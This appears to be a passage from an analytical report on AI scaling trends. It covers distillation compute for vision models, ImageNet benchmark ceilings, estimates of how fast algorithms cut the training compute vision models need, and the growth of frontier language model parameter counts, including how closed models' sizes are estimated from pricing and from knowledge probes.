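A fixed teacher also makes it possible to isolate the effect of architecture. In *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained nine designs of about 86 million parameters with the same procedure and the same teacher, the 86-million-parameter DINOv3. Accuracy on ImageNet-1K ranged from 79.1% to 82.3%, so architecture can make a difference of about three points. The plain ViT-Base of 2020 scored highest. The others were attempts to reduce the computation that attention requires, and the closest, Song and colleagues' own VECA, scored 82.2%. VECA lets patches exchange information only through a few dozen "core" tokens, so its attention computation grows linearly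 with the number of patches.

Later models learn from several teachers. Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues (2026), in *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)*, distilled three large vision models, DINOv3, SigLIP2 and SAM3, into networks of 412 and 631 million parameters. They report strong gains over the previous version with the same amount of computation. *SigLino* (2026) applies multi-teacher distillation to models as small as 30 million parameters.

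None of these students' parameter counts includes a teacher. By a rough estimate for the 86-million-parameter DINOv3, the omission is large. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and running a finished model takes two. Siméoni and colleagues trained the teacher for a million steps of 3.7 million tokens each, and the students for 1.25 million steps. The estimate assumes that the students used the same batch size and that a teacher processes only the two large crops of each image, as is usual with this method.

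| Work | Operations | Multiple of the student's own training |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 1 |
| Running the teacher for the student | 3.5 × 10²² | 15 |
| Training the teacher | 1.8 × 10²³ | 74 |

On this estimate, the student's own training is about 1% of the total. Siméoni and colleagues reduced the teacher's computation per student by training several students at once, so the teacher processed each image once for all of them. Five students of 21 to 840 million parameters would together need about 3.5 × 10²² operations for their own training, as much as the shared teacher's run.

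A forecast of the memory or time that a finished student needs can leave out the teacher, which affects neither. A forecast of total compute should count the teacher's compute once and divide it among all its students. Distillation can also save more compute than it uses. ViT-H+ needs 450 billion operations for a 256-pixel image, while its teacher needs 3,550 billion. By the same rough method, distilling ViT-H+ alone takes about 6 × 10²² operations, and using it instead of the teacher saves that much after about 19 billion images.

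Efficiency gains in vision models and parameter growth in frontier models are not independent trends. Some of the most capable small vision models exist because someone first trained a much larger one, so part of their parameter efficiency comes from scaling up.

### Label errors and the ceiling on ImageNet

Extra scale now improves ImageNet accuracy very little. CoAtNet-7 set a record of 90.88% in June 2021, and neither SoViT-400m/14 nor NFNet-F7+ passed it in 2023. Siméoni and colleagues describe an "accuracy plateau" in recent years. If wrong labels are the cause, the large amount of scale needed to gain the last few points is due more to the test than to the models.

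After pretraining on ImageNet-21K, DeiT-III's ViT-L scores 1.3 points higher than its ViT-B on the original ImageNet labels (87.0% against 85.7%), but only 0.5 points higher on ImageNet-ReaL, which has cleaned-up labels (90.0% against 89.5%). Part of the larger model's lead on the original labels may therefore come from predicting which of several defensible labels the annotators chose.

Faulty labels don't explain all of the slowing, though. *DeiT III* also gives results on ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 newer test images. The table shows the gain in points for each doubling of parameters, for models trained for 400 epochs on ImageNet-1K alone.

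| Step | Original labels | ReaL | ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S to ViT-B | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| ViT-B to ViT-L | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| ViT-L to ViT-H | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Returns drop after ViT-B on all three tests, including the one with new images and the one with better labels. A shortage of training images is a likely cause, because the larger models improve so much when trained on ImageNet-21K or JFT.

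With abundant data, harder tests separate models that ImageNet no longer can. The students of DINOv3 show this well.

| DINOv3 student | Parameters | ReaL | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 21M | 87.0% | 50.9% |
| ViT-B | 86M | 89.3% | 64.1% |
| ViT-L | 300M | 90.2% | 74.8% |
| ViT-H+ | 840M | 90.3% | 78.6% |

From ViT-L to ViT-H+, accuracy rises by 0.1 points on ReaL and 3.8 on ObjectNet. Rival models of 300 to 400 million parameters, trained on captioned images, also score between 90.1% and 90.3% on ReaL. Since models trained so differently reach about the same score, ReaL is probably close to its limit. Gains on ObjectNet also slow somewhat, but the slowing starts later and leaves more room for improvement.

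Siméoni and colleagues reported ReaL scores for these smaller models, but no scores on the original labels. *CanViT* (2026) reports that new classifiers trained on the same frozen networks matched or beat all the published ReaL scores, so even that test depends slightly on who trains the final layer.

The parameter saving also depends on the choice of test. DINOv3's ViT-B, which has 86 million parameters, scores 89.3% on ReaL and 64.1% on ObjectNet. By interpolation between DINOv2's two larger students, a DINOv2 model would need about 147 million parameters to match it on ReaL and about 271 million on ObjectNet. The saving is therefore a factor of 1.7 on ReaL and 3.2 on ObjectNet, and the whole difference comes from how close each test is to its ceiling.

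## Estimating how fast algorithms cut the compute vision models need

A small network can take more compute to train than a large one, so compute must be forecast separately from network size. The forecast uses the rate of algorithmic progress, which is how fast the training compute needed for a given accuracy falls, excluding gains from better chips. Two pairs of researchers have estimated this rate for ImageNet. One pair compared the compute that successive networks needed to reach the same accuracy and found that it halved every 16 months. The other fitted an equation to published results and estimated that it halved every nine months.

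### Training later networks to AlexNet's accuracy

AlexNet is the convolutional network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used it as their yardstick. Their AlexNet reached a top-5 accuracy of 79.1%, which means that the correct label was among its first five guesses for 79.1% of test images. They then trained later networks from public code and noted how many epochs each one took to match AlexNet. For EfficientNet they relied on training records from its designers. The training compute is

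compute = operations per image × images per epoch × epochs × 3

The factor of 3 covers the forward pass, which produces a guess, and the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the weights and takes about twice as much arithmetic. The table shows the networks that set a new record for low compute.

| Network | Date | Operations per image | Epochs to match AlexNet | Compute saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
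| AlexNet | June 2012 | 0.77B | 90 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 2.00B | 8 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 0.57B | 11 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 0.14B | 24 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 0.14B | 20 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | May 2019 | 0.39B | 4 | 44 |

Training AlexNet took about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, while training EfficientNet-B0 to the same accuracy took about 6.0 × 10¹⁵, or 44 times fewer. By the halving-time formula used for parameters, a 44-fold reduction over 83 months means the compute needed halved about every 15 months, close to the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown report. They estimate that Moore's law improved hardware efficiency 11-fold over the same period.

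Doing less arithmetic per image accounts for only a factor of 2 in the 44-fold saving, and training for fewer epochs accounts for the other factor of 22. GoogLeNet did 2.6 times as much arithmetic per image as AlexNet, but it matched AlexNet's accuracy after 8 epochs instead of 90.

Savings in parameters can be much larger than savings in training compute. SqueezeNet's designers reported in 2016 that it matched AlexNet's accuracy with 50 times fewer parameters. When Hernandez and Brown trained a SqueezeNet, it took 53 epochs to reach that accuracy and used only 3.6 times less compute than AlexNet. VGG-11, which ends up more accurate than AlexNet, needed 38% more compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy.

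Hernandez and Brown also looked briefly at the compute needed to run a trained network. EfficientNet-B0 came three and a half years after ResNet-50 and matched its accuracy with a tenth of the operations per image, which means the compute needed halved every 13 months.

### How firm the 16 months are

Small decisions about training had large effects on these numbers. The standard procedure cuts the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment, tenfold after 30 epochs, so many networks jumped to AlexNet's accuracy at exactly epoch 31. When Hernandez and Brown lowered the rate smoothly instead, the networks reached that accuracy sooner. This often raised the measured compute saving by a factor of two to four, without meaningfully changing final accuracy.

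The estimate also depends on how long AlexNet was trained. It had already reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs, and if training had stopped there, the overall saving would have been 30-fold. Other choices make the estimate too low. The later networks were built for much higher accuracy than AlexNet's, and Hernandez and Brown barely tuned them for the lower target. When they shrank a ResNet-50 to a more suitable size, the smaller version needed 2.1 times less compute to match AlexNet.

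They also tried a harder threshold, ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy of 92.9%, and report a tenfold saving and a halving time of 17 months. But OpenAI's summary of the study lists 17 teraflop/s-days for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for EfficientNet-B1, which is a 23-fold saving. (A teraflop/s-day is a trillion operations per second, sustained for a day.) The 0.75 probably leaves out the factor of 3 for the forward and backward passes, since otherwise EfficientNet-B1 would use fewer operations per image than the smaller B0. Correcting for this reduces the saving to 7.6-fold. The networks are three and a half to four years apart, which gives a halving time of 14 to 16 months, so the harder threshold still gives about the same rate.

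The 44-fold figure covers only final training runs, so it leaves out the compute for the automated search that produced EfficientNet-B0.

### Fitting an equation to published results

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, did not train any networks. They collected the date, ImageNet accuracy, training set size and estimated training compute of 124 published models, and fitted one equation to all of them. Apart from random scatter, it makes top-1 accuracy P the product of a compute term and a data term:

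P = S(C) × S(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images)

C is effective compute and D is effective data, both on a logarithmic scale. S is the logistic function, S(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a proportion between 0 and 1. Compute is in multiples of the 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations that Erdil and Besiroglu estimate for AlexNet, and images are in multiples of ImageNet-1K's 1.28 million. Hernandez and Brown's figure for AlexNet is lower mainly because they count a multiply-add as one operation, not two.

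For AlexNet, both logarithms are zero, so only the constants 0.889 and 1.783 remain. They give S(C) = 0.71 and S(D) = 0.86, which multiply to a predicted accuracy of 61%. AlexNet's actual accuracy was about 63%.

The other coefficients say how fast accuracy improves from there:

- 0.154 is the return on compute. At high accuracy, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the error that comes from limited compute.
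- 0.063 is the return on images. Ten times the images remove about 14% of the error that comes from limited data.
- 0.159 is the yearly gain from algorithms that make better use of compute.
- 0.019 is the yearly gain from algorithms that make better use of images. It is too small to distinguish from zero.

The halving time follows from the two compute coefficients. Halving a model's compute lowers C by 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107, and a year of better algorithms raises it by 0.159. The time needed to make up for the halving is therefore

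halving time = 0.154 × 0.693 / 0.159 = 0.67 years, or about 8 months

Erdil and Besiroglu got their headline figure of nine months by refitting the equation to random resamplings of the data and averaging the resulting halving times. The average was 8.95 months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. That interval includes Hernandez and Brown's 16 months and corresponds to a yearly gain of between 1.4-fold and eightfold. Erdil and Besiroglu's paper also reports a yearly gain of about 101%, but this is a change in the natural logarithm, so it corresponds to a 2.7-fold gain rather than a doubling.

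The equation resembles a well-known formula for language models, in which performance depends on parameters and data. Erdil and Besiroglu replaced parameters with training compute because that fitted the ImageNet results better. This suggests that compute is a better measure than parameters of what goes into a vision model, probably because it also reflects image size and training length.

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that better algorithms mainly save compute, not data. They use "data" to mean the number of distinct images, so repeated passes over the same images count as compute. Hernandez and Brown use "data" differently, so the large saving in epochs they found does not conflict with this conclusion.

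### How the choice of threshold changes the rate

The fitted equation can also show what a fixed-threshold study would find at other accuracies. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated the following halving times.

| Top-1 accuracy to reach | Halving time |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.7 months |

The longest estimate is more than ten times the shortest. The measured saving depends on the performance threshold used. It is moderate for an easy threshold, which an old design can reach with some extra compute, but it has no upper limit if the threshold is so hard that the old design can't reach it with any amount of compute.

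Nearly all of the tenfold range comes from the last row, which follows from the coefficients. With ImageNet-1K's images alone, the data term for 2012 is S(1.783), or 0.856, so the equation keeps every 2012 model below 85.6%, however much compute it gets. By 2022 the limit has risen to 87.8%. A threshold of 84% is just below the 2012 limit, so even a small rise in the limit saves a lot of compute. For a threshold of 88%, no amount of compute is enough until about 2023, when the compute required becomes finite and starts to fall. The choice of threshold makes little difference up to about 80%.

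Erdil and Besiroglu give AlexNet's low accuracy as one reason Hernandez and Brown found slower progress. Their own table doesn't support this, since it gives under eight months at 60% accuracy. Their other reason is that reimplementations of old networks benefit from newer software, such as faster routines for graphics chips. But a faster routine does the same arithmetic, so it doesn't change compute estimates when researchers count operations from the network's design. It could affect only the estimates that Erdil and Besiroglu inferred from training time.

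Training procedures look like a better explanation. Hernandez and Brown trained nearly every network with the same optimiser and batch size, so they mostly measured the effect of architecture. Erdil and Besiroglu used published results, each obtained with the training methods of its day. The retraining of ResNet-50 showed that those methods matter a lot.

### Dividing the credit between algorithms, compute and data

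Erdil and Besiroglu also asked how much of the gain in accuracy came from each source. The answer depends on which source is counted first, because each gain leaves less room for the next. Suppose a 2022 model has 1,000 times AlexNet's compute and the same training images. The equation predicts 85.3% accuracy for this model, compared with 60.7% for AlexNet. If ten years of better algorithms are counted first, they account for 20.3 points of the gain and compute accounts for 4.3. If compute is counted first, it accounts for 14.3 points and algorithms account for 10.4.

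A Shapley value is a factor's average contribution over all possible orders of making the changes. Here it is 15.3 points for algorithms, or 62% of the gain, and 9.3 for compute. If the data changes as well, there are six orders. The table shows three of Erdil and Besiroglu's comparisons. ResNeXt-101 is a convolutional network from 2016, BiT-L is a large ResNet that Google pretrained on JFT-300M, and ViT-e is a very large Google transformer.

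| Improvement | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | no change in data |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |

Erdil and Besiroglu put the overall split at roughly 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data in *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (2022), their summary for the research group Epoch. Algorithms have a smaller share in the later comparisons, but that doesn't show algorithmic progress slowed, because the equation assumes a constant yearly rate. Erdil and Besiroglu say their data is too limited to test that assumption.

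The accuracy gains printed next to these shares contain an error. The paper lists 23.7 points from AlexNet to ResNet-50 and 10.4 from ResNet-50 to BiT-L, but only 24.2 for the whole span from AlexNet to BiT-L, so the first figure should be about 13.8.

### What the fitted estimate leaves out

Erdil and Besiroglu excluded every model found by architecture search because they thought these models probably scale differently. This removed EfficientNet, the most efficient network in Hernandez and Brown's study. They also excluded reimplementations because they found the reported results unreliable. The data used to fit their equation therefore include no old networks trained with new methods, so the yearly gain it estimates combines progress in architecture with progress in training. They took at most three of the top models from each paper, which probably favours large networks over small, efficient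 ones.

The data ends in 2022. CoAtNet and MaxViT were both released early enough to be included and seem to meet the selection rules, but the paper doesn't mention any model from either family. A forecaster would have to check the full list of 124 models, which is in a GitHub repository, to see whether the nine-month estimate already reflects these two families.

One of the researchers described further limits in a LessWrong discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*. More than half the models share the same training set, which leaves the effect of data very uncertain. The equation lets accuracy approach 100%, although perhaps 1 to 2% of ImageNet's labels are wrong. It also assumes that compute and algorithms can substitute for each other, which can't be tested with this data. The researcher called ImageNet-1K a bad benchmark for vision models, chosen because older models had no results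 on better ones, and wouldn't trust the equation far outside the range of the data.

Another participant objected that the yearly gain does not come from the passage of time alone. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which take compute, so progress might slow if compute stopped growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) raises a similar possibility for language models.

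How researchers allocate compute can also bias the estimate. Whitfill (2025) makes this point in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, about a language-model study with a similar method. If researchers give the most compute to their best designs, and the data doesn't record design quality, the fitted effect of compute will include some of the accuracy that came from the design. In the vision equation, this would tend to make 0.154 too high and 0.159 too low, so the true halving time would be shorter than the estimate.

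### Estimates since 2022

Nobody appears to have published a newer rate of algorithmic progress for vision, and later works that cite a rate still use one of these two. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites the 44-fold saving and the 16-month halving time. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of research productivity, lists nine months for computer vision. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model*, a forecasting tool, starts from a gain of 0.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of 2.5) a year, which is equivalent to the nine-month halving time.

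The fixed-size record allows a rough update using Hernandez and Brown's method. MaxViT-S and CoAtFormer-T both trained for 300 epochs on ImageNet-1K at 224 pixels and score about 84.4%, so their training compute differs only in the number of operations per image. That number fell from 11.7 billion for MaxViT-S to 4.5 billion for CoAtFormer-T in the 28 months to August 2024, halving every 20 months. The halving time is 13 months if the comparison starts instead with CoAtNet-3, which used 34.7 billion operations per image and scored 84.5% in June 2021. Both estimates depend on CoAtFormer-T's accuracy, which is unconfirmed.

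## Estimating how fast frontier models have grown

Calculating a growth rate for frontier models requires dated parameter counts, which are harder to get than ImageNet scores. OpenAI published GPT-3's size in 2020 but not GPT-4's, and Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading models either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that frontier labs have stopped reporting parameter counts, and that the counts still reported have stayed near one trillion for three years. A series that runs to 2026 has to combine developers' published figures with an executive's public statements and outsiders' estimates. The growth rate depends heavily on which of these a forecaster accepts.

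### A dated series

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Basis for the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 117M | 117M | Published |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175B | 175B | Published |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 1.8T | – | Outside estimate |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 200B | – | Outside estimate |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | about 400B | – | Outside estimate |
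| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405B | 405B | Published |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 671B | 37B | Published |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3T | – | Stated by Elon Musk |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1T | 32B | Published |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 3T | – | Stated by Elon Musk |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1.6T | 49B | Published |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8T | 104B | Published |
| Grok 5 | not released | 6T | – | Stated by Elon Musk |

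GPT-1, GPT-3 and Llama 3.1 are dense models, which use all their weights for every token. The DeepSeek and Kimi models are mixtures of experts and use 3% to 6% of their weights for each token.

The figures up to 2024 come from Erdil's (2024) Epoch AI article, *Frontier language models have become much smaller*. The total and active parameter counts for DeepSeek V4 Pro come from Thompson's (2026) public table of model sizes. Kimi K3 is the best documented of the recent models. Its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, announced 2.8 trillion parameters in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, and its model card, *Kimi K3*, adds the active count of 104 billion. NVIDIA, which also hosts the model, lists the same two numbers. Each token passes through about 16 of 896 expert blocks, according to Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, and storing the weights at 16 bits each takes about 5.6 terabytes.

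The Grok figures are weaker evidence because they come from Musk, whose company xAI develops the models. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reported that he told an investment conference in November 2025 that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 or Grok 4, and that he planned to release it in early 2026. In April 2026 he said that xAI was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, but he didn't specify which would become Grok 5. Grok 5 was still unreleased in early December, according to ifeng's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). A forecaster should leave Grok 5 out of the series until xAI releases it.

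Meanwhile, the Grok that people could use had become smaller. In June 2026 xAI finished training a 1.5-trillion-parameter model, about three times the size of its production model at the time, according to Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026). That puts the production model at about 0.5 trillion parameters, a sixth of the size Musk gave for Grok 4. xAI then built Grok 4.5 on the new model, according to Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*. A series that included only the largest Grok models would not show the drop to 0.5 trillion.

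### Growth until GPT-4, then a reversal

Parameter counts rose about 1,500-fold in the two years from GPT-1 to GPT-3, and roughly tenfold in the two years and nine months from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Erdil calculated that if the second pace had continued, frontier models would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by December 2024. Instead, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably much smaller than GPT-4.

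OpenAI and Anthropic haven't confirmed either size. Erdil inferred them from how fast the companies served their models and how much they charged. To produce a token, a server must read the model's weights from memory. When it handles many users at once, their tokens need different experts, so it must read nearly all the weights at every step. Sixteen of Nvidia's H200 chips can together read about 77 terabytes per second. With one byte per weight, they could read a 1.8-trillion-parameter model at most 43 times a second and a 200-billion-parameter model at most 384 times. A user gets tokens much faster from the smaller model, and each chip can serve more users, which lowers the cost per token.

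| Model | Tokens per second for one user | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | – | $60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | at most about 55 | $30 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 |
| GPT-4o | 100 to 150 | $10 |

Erdil compared these figures with a model of what it would cost to serve scaled-down versions of GPT-4 on H200 chips at $3 per chip-hour. GPT-4o's speed and price fitted a version about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or roughly 200 billion parameters. Erdil warned that this could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The estimate of 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is even less certain. A very well-optimised setup might even have served the original GPT-4 at Sonnet's speed and price without losing money, so the 400 billion estimate assumes that Anthropic charged well above cost.

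Open models gave independent evidence of the reversal. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed the original GPT-4 on an index that combines many benchmarks.

Estimating a model's size from its speed and price works less well for newer models. Lower numerical precision, better chips and thinner profit margins can all make a large model look small. Thompson notes that price also depends more on active parameters than on total parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 23 times as many parameters as Llama 3.3 but uses only 49 billion of them per token, so it does less arithmetic per token than Llama 3.3.

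### Why developers made models smaller

Erdil's main explanation is demand. Before ChatGPT, developers chose the model size that reached a given capability with the least training compute. Once millions of people used the models, the compute needed to answer them mattered too. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and generating text takes about two, so a smaller model trained on more text can need the same compute to train and much less to use. The table compares two hypothetical dense models that each generate 50 trillion tokens for users.

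| | 400B parameters, 8T training tokens | 100B parameters, 32T training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations | 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations |
| Answering users | 4.0 × 10²⁵ operations | 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations |
| Total | 5.9 × 10²⁵ operations | 2.9 × 10²⁵ operations |

The smaller model would be somewhat less capable, but its developer could use part of the saved compute to train it further. Meta did this between Llama 2 and Llama 3, keeping the 70-billion-parameter version the same size while increasing its training data from 2 trillion to 15 trillion tokens.

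Distillation improved small models further. Erdil thought OpenAI and Anthropic had probably distilled GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from larger models, as Meta later did with DINOv3. If so, the largest existing models were bigger than the ones on sale, and the drop in the series partly reflects which models the companies chose to release.

A change in scaling laws, the formulas for dividing a training budget between model size and data, had a similar effect. The first influential formula, from 2020, implied about 1.7 training tokens per parameter, and its 2022 successor, Chinchilla, implied about 20. Developers who switched to the newer formula trained smaller models on more text with the same compute.

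The remaining causes are reasoning at run time and synthetic data. A model that writes ten hidden reasoning tokens for every token a user sees has to produce each one quickly and at low cost, which favours a small model. Synthetic data is text that models generate for training. Generating it takes compute, so developers can use more compute for training without enlarging the model.

### Did growth resume?

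Erdil expected models to stop shrinking because the switch to Chinchilla scaling could happen only once, demand was unlikely to jump as suddenly again, and better chips would make larger models affordable. He gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models, due in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4.

Nobody outside the companies can fully check this forecast, because OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published the sizes of GPT-5 and Claude 4, which Erdil named as examples of the next generation. Grok 3 fits the forecast if Musk's figure of 3 trillion parameters is right, but DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion, does not.

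In his second forecast, he gave a 60% chance that frontier models would grow less than tenfold in the three years after that generation appeared. That period ends around 2028, and the forecast is on track so far. Even the 10-trillion-parameter model that Musk says xAI is training would be only 3.3 times the size of Grok 3 and 5.6 times the estimate for GPT-4.

Among models with published parameter counts, growth resumed. DeepSeek's models grew from 671 billion parameters to 1.6 trillion in 15 months. Moonshot AI's grew from 1 trillion, as listed in its *Kimi-K2* (2025), to 2.8 trillion in 12 months. That made Kimi K3 the largest model with public weights, ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, as Caixin's *Kimi发2.8万亿参数模型K3 称是最大开源模型* (2026) reported. Days later, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max, a 2.4-trillion-parameter model. Donghai Securities described a rapid move among Chinese developers from billions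 of parameters to trillions, as quoted in Chang's *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (2026).

### Sizing closed models by what they remember

Researchers can also estimate a closed model's size from how well it recalls obscure facts, which depends on total rather than active parameters. A model can't work out the founding year of a small museum by reasoning, so to answer correctly it must have stored the date, and each weight can hold only a few bits of such knowledge. Bojie Li, chief scientist at Pine AI, built a test on this principle in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. It has 1,400 questions in seven tiers, from national capitals to the research fields of little-known computer scientists.

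Li first gave the test to open models of known size and fitted a straight line:

score = α × log₁₀(parameters in billions) + β

Turning the equation round gives a size for any model that can answer the questions. In the version of April 2026, α was 0.147 and β was 0.132, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.719:

parameters = 10^((0.719 − 0.132) / 0.147) ≈ 9,800 billion

Li's unrounded estimate of 9.7 trillion parameters spread quickly on social media. But the largest open model used to fit the line had 1.6 trillion parameters, so the estimate extrapolates to six times that size. It is also sensitive to the model's score, since one extra percentage point raises the estimate by 17%.

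Benjamin and Lawrence (2026) reran the analysis in *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a post on the forum LessWrong. They made two corrections that together cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters.

The first correction concerned scoring. A right answer scored 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. A small model that got 20 of a tier's 200 questions right and 100 wrong, and declined the rest, would score (20 − 100) / 200, or −0.40, for that tier. The paper said that negative scores would be kept, but Li's code raised them to zero.

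The floor mostly helped small models, which guess more often when they don't know an answer. Benjamin and Lawrence found that models with under a billion parameters averaged about 0.05 with the floor at zero and −0.39 without it, while models with over 500 billion fell only from 0.57 to 0.51. Removing the floor made the line much steeper. A ten-point lead had implied a model 4.8 times larger, but without the floor it implied one only 2.3 times larger, so GPT-5.5's lead over the open models implied a much smaller parameter count. Li later confirmed that removing the floor alone cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning from 8.8 trillion to 1.9 trillion parameters.

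The second correction removed about 130 questions that were ambiguous or had wrong answers in the key. For a question about which country Cape Simpson is in, the key listed only Greenland, but Alaska and Antarctica each have a Cape Simpson too. About a quarter of the questions on researchers used a name that several well-cited researchers share.

Benjamin and Lawrence trust their estimate of 1.5 trillion parameters no more than Li's 9.7 trillion. Their estimate's 90% range runs from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion, and they knew some faulty questions remained. They mainly argue that the method is unreliable for closed models, because the two corrections together changed the estimate more than sixfold. The corrected line also didn't always do better than the original on models of known size.

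| Model | Actual size | Li's first estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 235B | 235B | 113B | 145B |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | 589B | 564B |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671B | 424B | 760B |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,040B | 3,121B | 680B |

Li accepted the criticism in a reply under the post and listed ten combinations of scoring rules and calibration models. The resulting estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, and Li concluded that "no single point estimate is honest". Li had chosen the original settings because they fitted the open models closely. Smaller penalties for wrong answers fitted slightly better, but one that Benjamin and Lawrence tried produced size estimates for closed models that they thought seemed quite low. A good fit to models below 1.6 trillion parameters therefore doesn't show which settings are right for larger ones.

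The current version of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* removes 89 faulty questions and drops the penalty for wrong answers, which makes the floor irrelevant. It estimates that GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Its estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4 are about 2.1 and 2.0 trillion. Musk's figure of 3 trillion is well within the ranges for both Grok models, but each range spans a factor of ten, so this is a weak test of the estimates.

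Refusals also make models look smaller than they are, because a model that declines to answer gets the same score as one that doesn't know. Without extended reasoning, the estimates are about 1.3 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 538 billion for Opus 4.7 and 236 billion for Opus 4.8. Li attributes the decline to more frequent refusals rather than to smaller models, and treats such estimates as lower bounds.

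Agreement between methods can also be accidental. Thompson estimated from prices, benchmark scores and other clues that Claude Opus 4.6 has about 5 trillion parameters, and counted Li's first estimate of 5.3 trillion as a match. Li has since revised that estimate to 1.6 trillion. Thompson's estimate of 3 trillion parameters each for Grok 3 and Grok 4 is better evidence for the method because it came before Musk gave the same figure, but success with one family of models can't validate the method for others.

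### Growth rates over different periods

The yearly growth factor between two models is

yearly growth = (N_new / N_old)^(1 / years between them)

Kimi K3 has 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and came out 6.1 years later, so total parameters grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year (16^(1/6.1)). The table applies this formula to several periods. A factor below one means the parameter count fell.

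| Period | Models compared | Yearly growth, total | Yearly growth, active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2020 | GPT-1 to GPT-3 | 40 | 40 |
| 2020 to 2023 | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 2.3 | – |
| 2023 to 2026 | GPT-4 to Kimi K3 | 1.14 | – |
| 2025 to 2026, published counts | DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 2025 to 2026, with Musk's figures | Grok 3 to Kimi K3 | 0.95 | – |
| 2020 to 2026 | GPT-3 to Kimi K3 | 1.6 | 0.92 |

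The two rows that involve GPT-4 depend on an unconfirmed estimate of its size. If the true size is anywhere from half to double 1.8 trillion parameters, growth from 2020 to 2023 was between 1.8-fold and 3.0-fold a year, and the change from 2023 to 2026 was between a 7% yearly fall and a 40% yearly rise.

The two rows for 2025 to 2026 both end with Kimi K3, but their results depend on the starting model. Total parameters doubled about every nine months when measured from DeepSeek-R1, but fell slightly when measured from Grok 3, which was released a month later. Kimi K3 set a size record among models with public weights, but it is slightly smaller than Musk's figure for Grok 3. Much of the 2.6-fold growth therefore reflects Chinese developers catching up with a size that others had already reached. The growth rate is fair for open models but probably too high for the frontier as a whole.

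Active parameters, those used for each token, fell by about 40% from GPT-3 (175 billion) to Kimi K3 (104 billion), while total parameters rose 16-fold. Active counts were lowest in between, at 37 billion for DeepSeek-R1 and 32 billion for Kimi K2. They have since risen quickly but unevenly, more than tripling in a year from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 but growing by only a third in 15 months from DeepSeek-R1 to DeepSeek V4 Pro. Training compute for frontier language models has grown much faster than either count, at about fivefold a year according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

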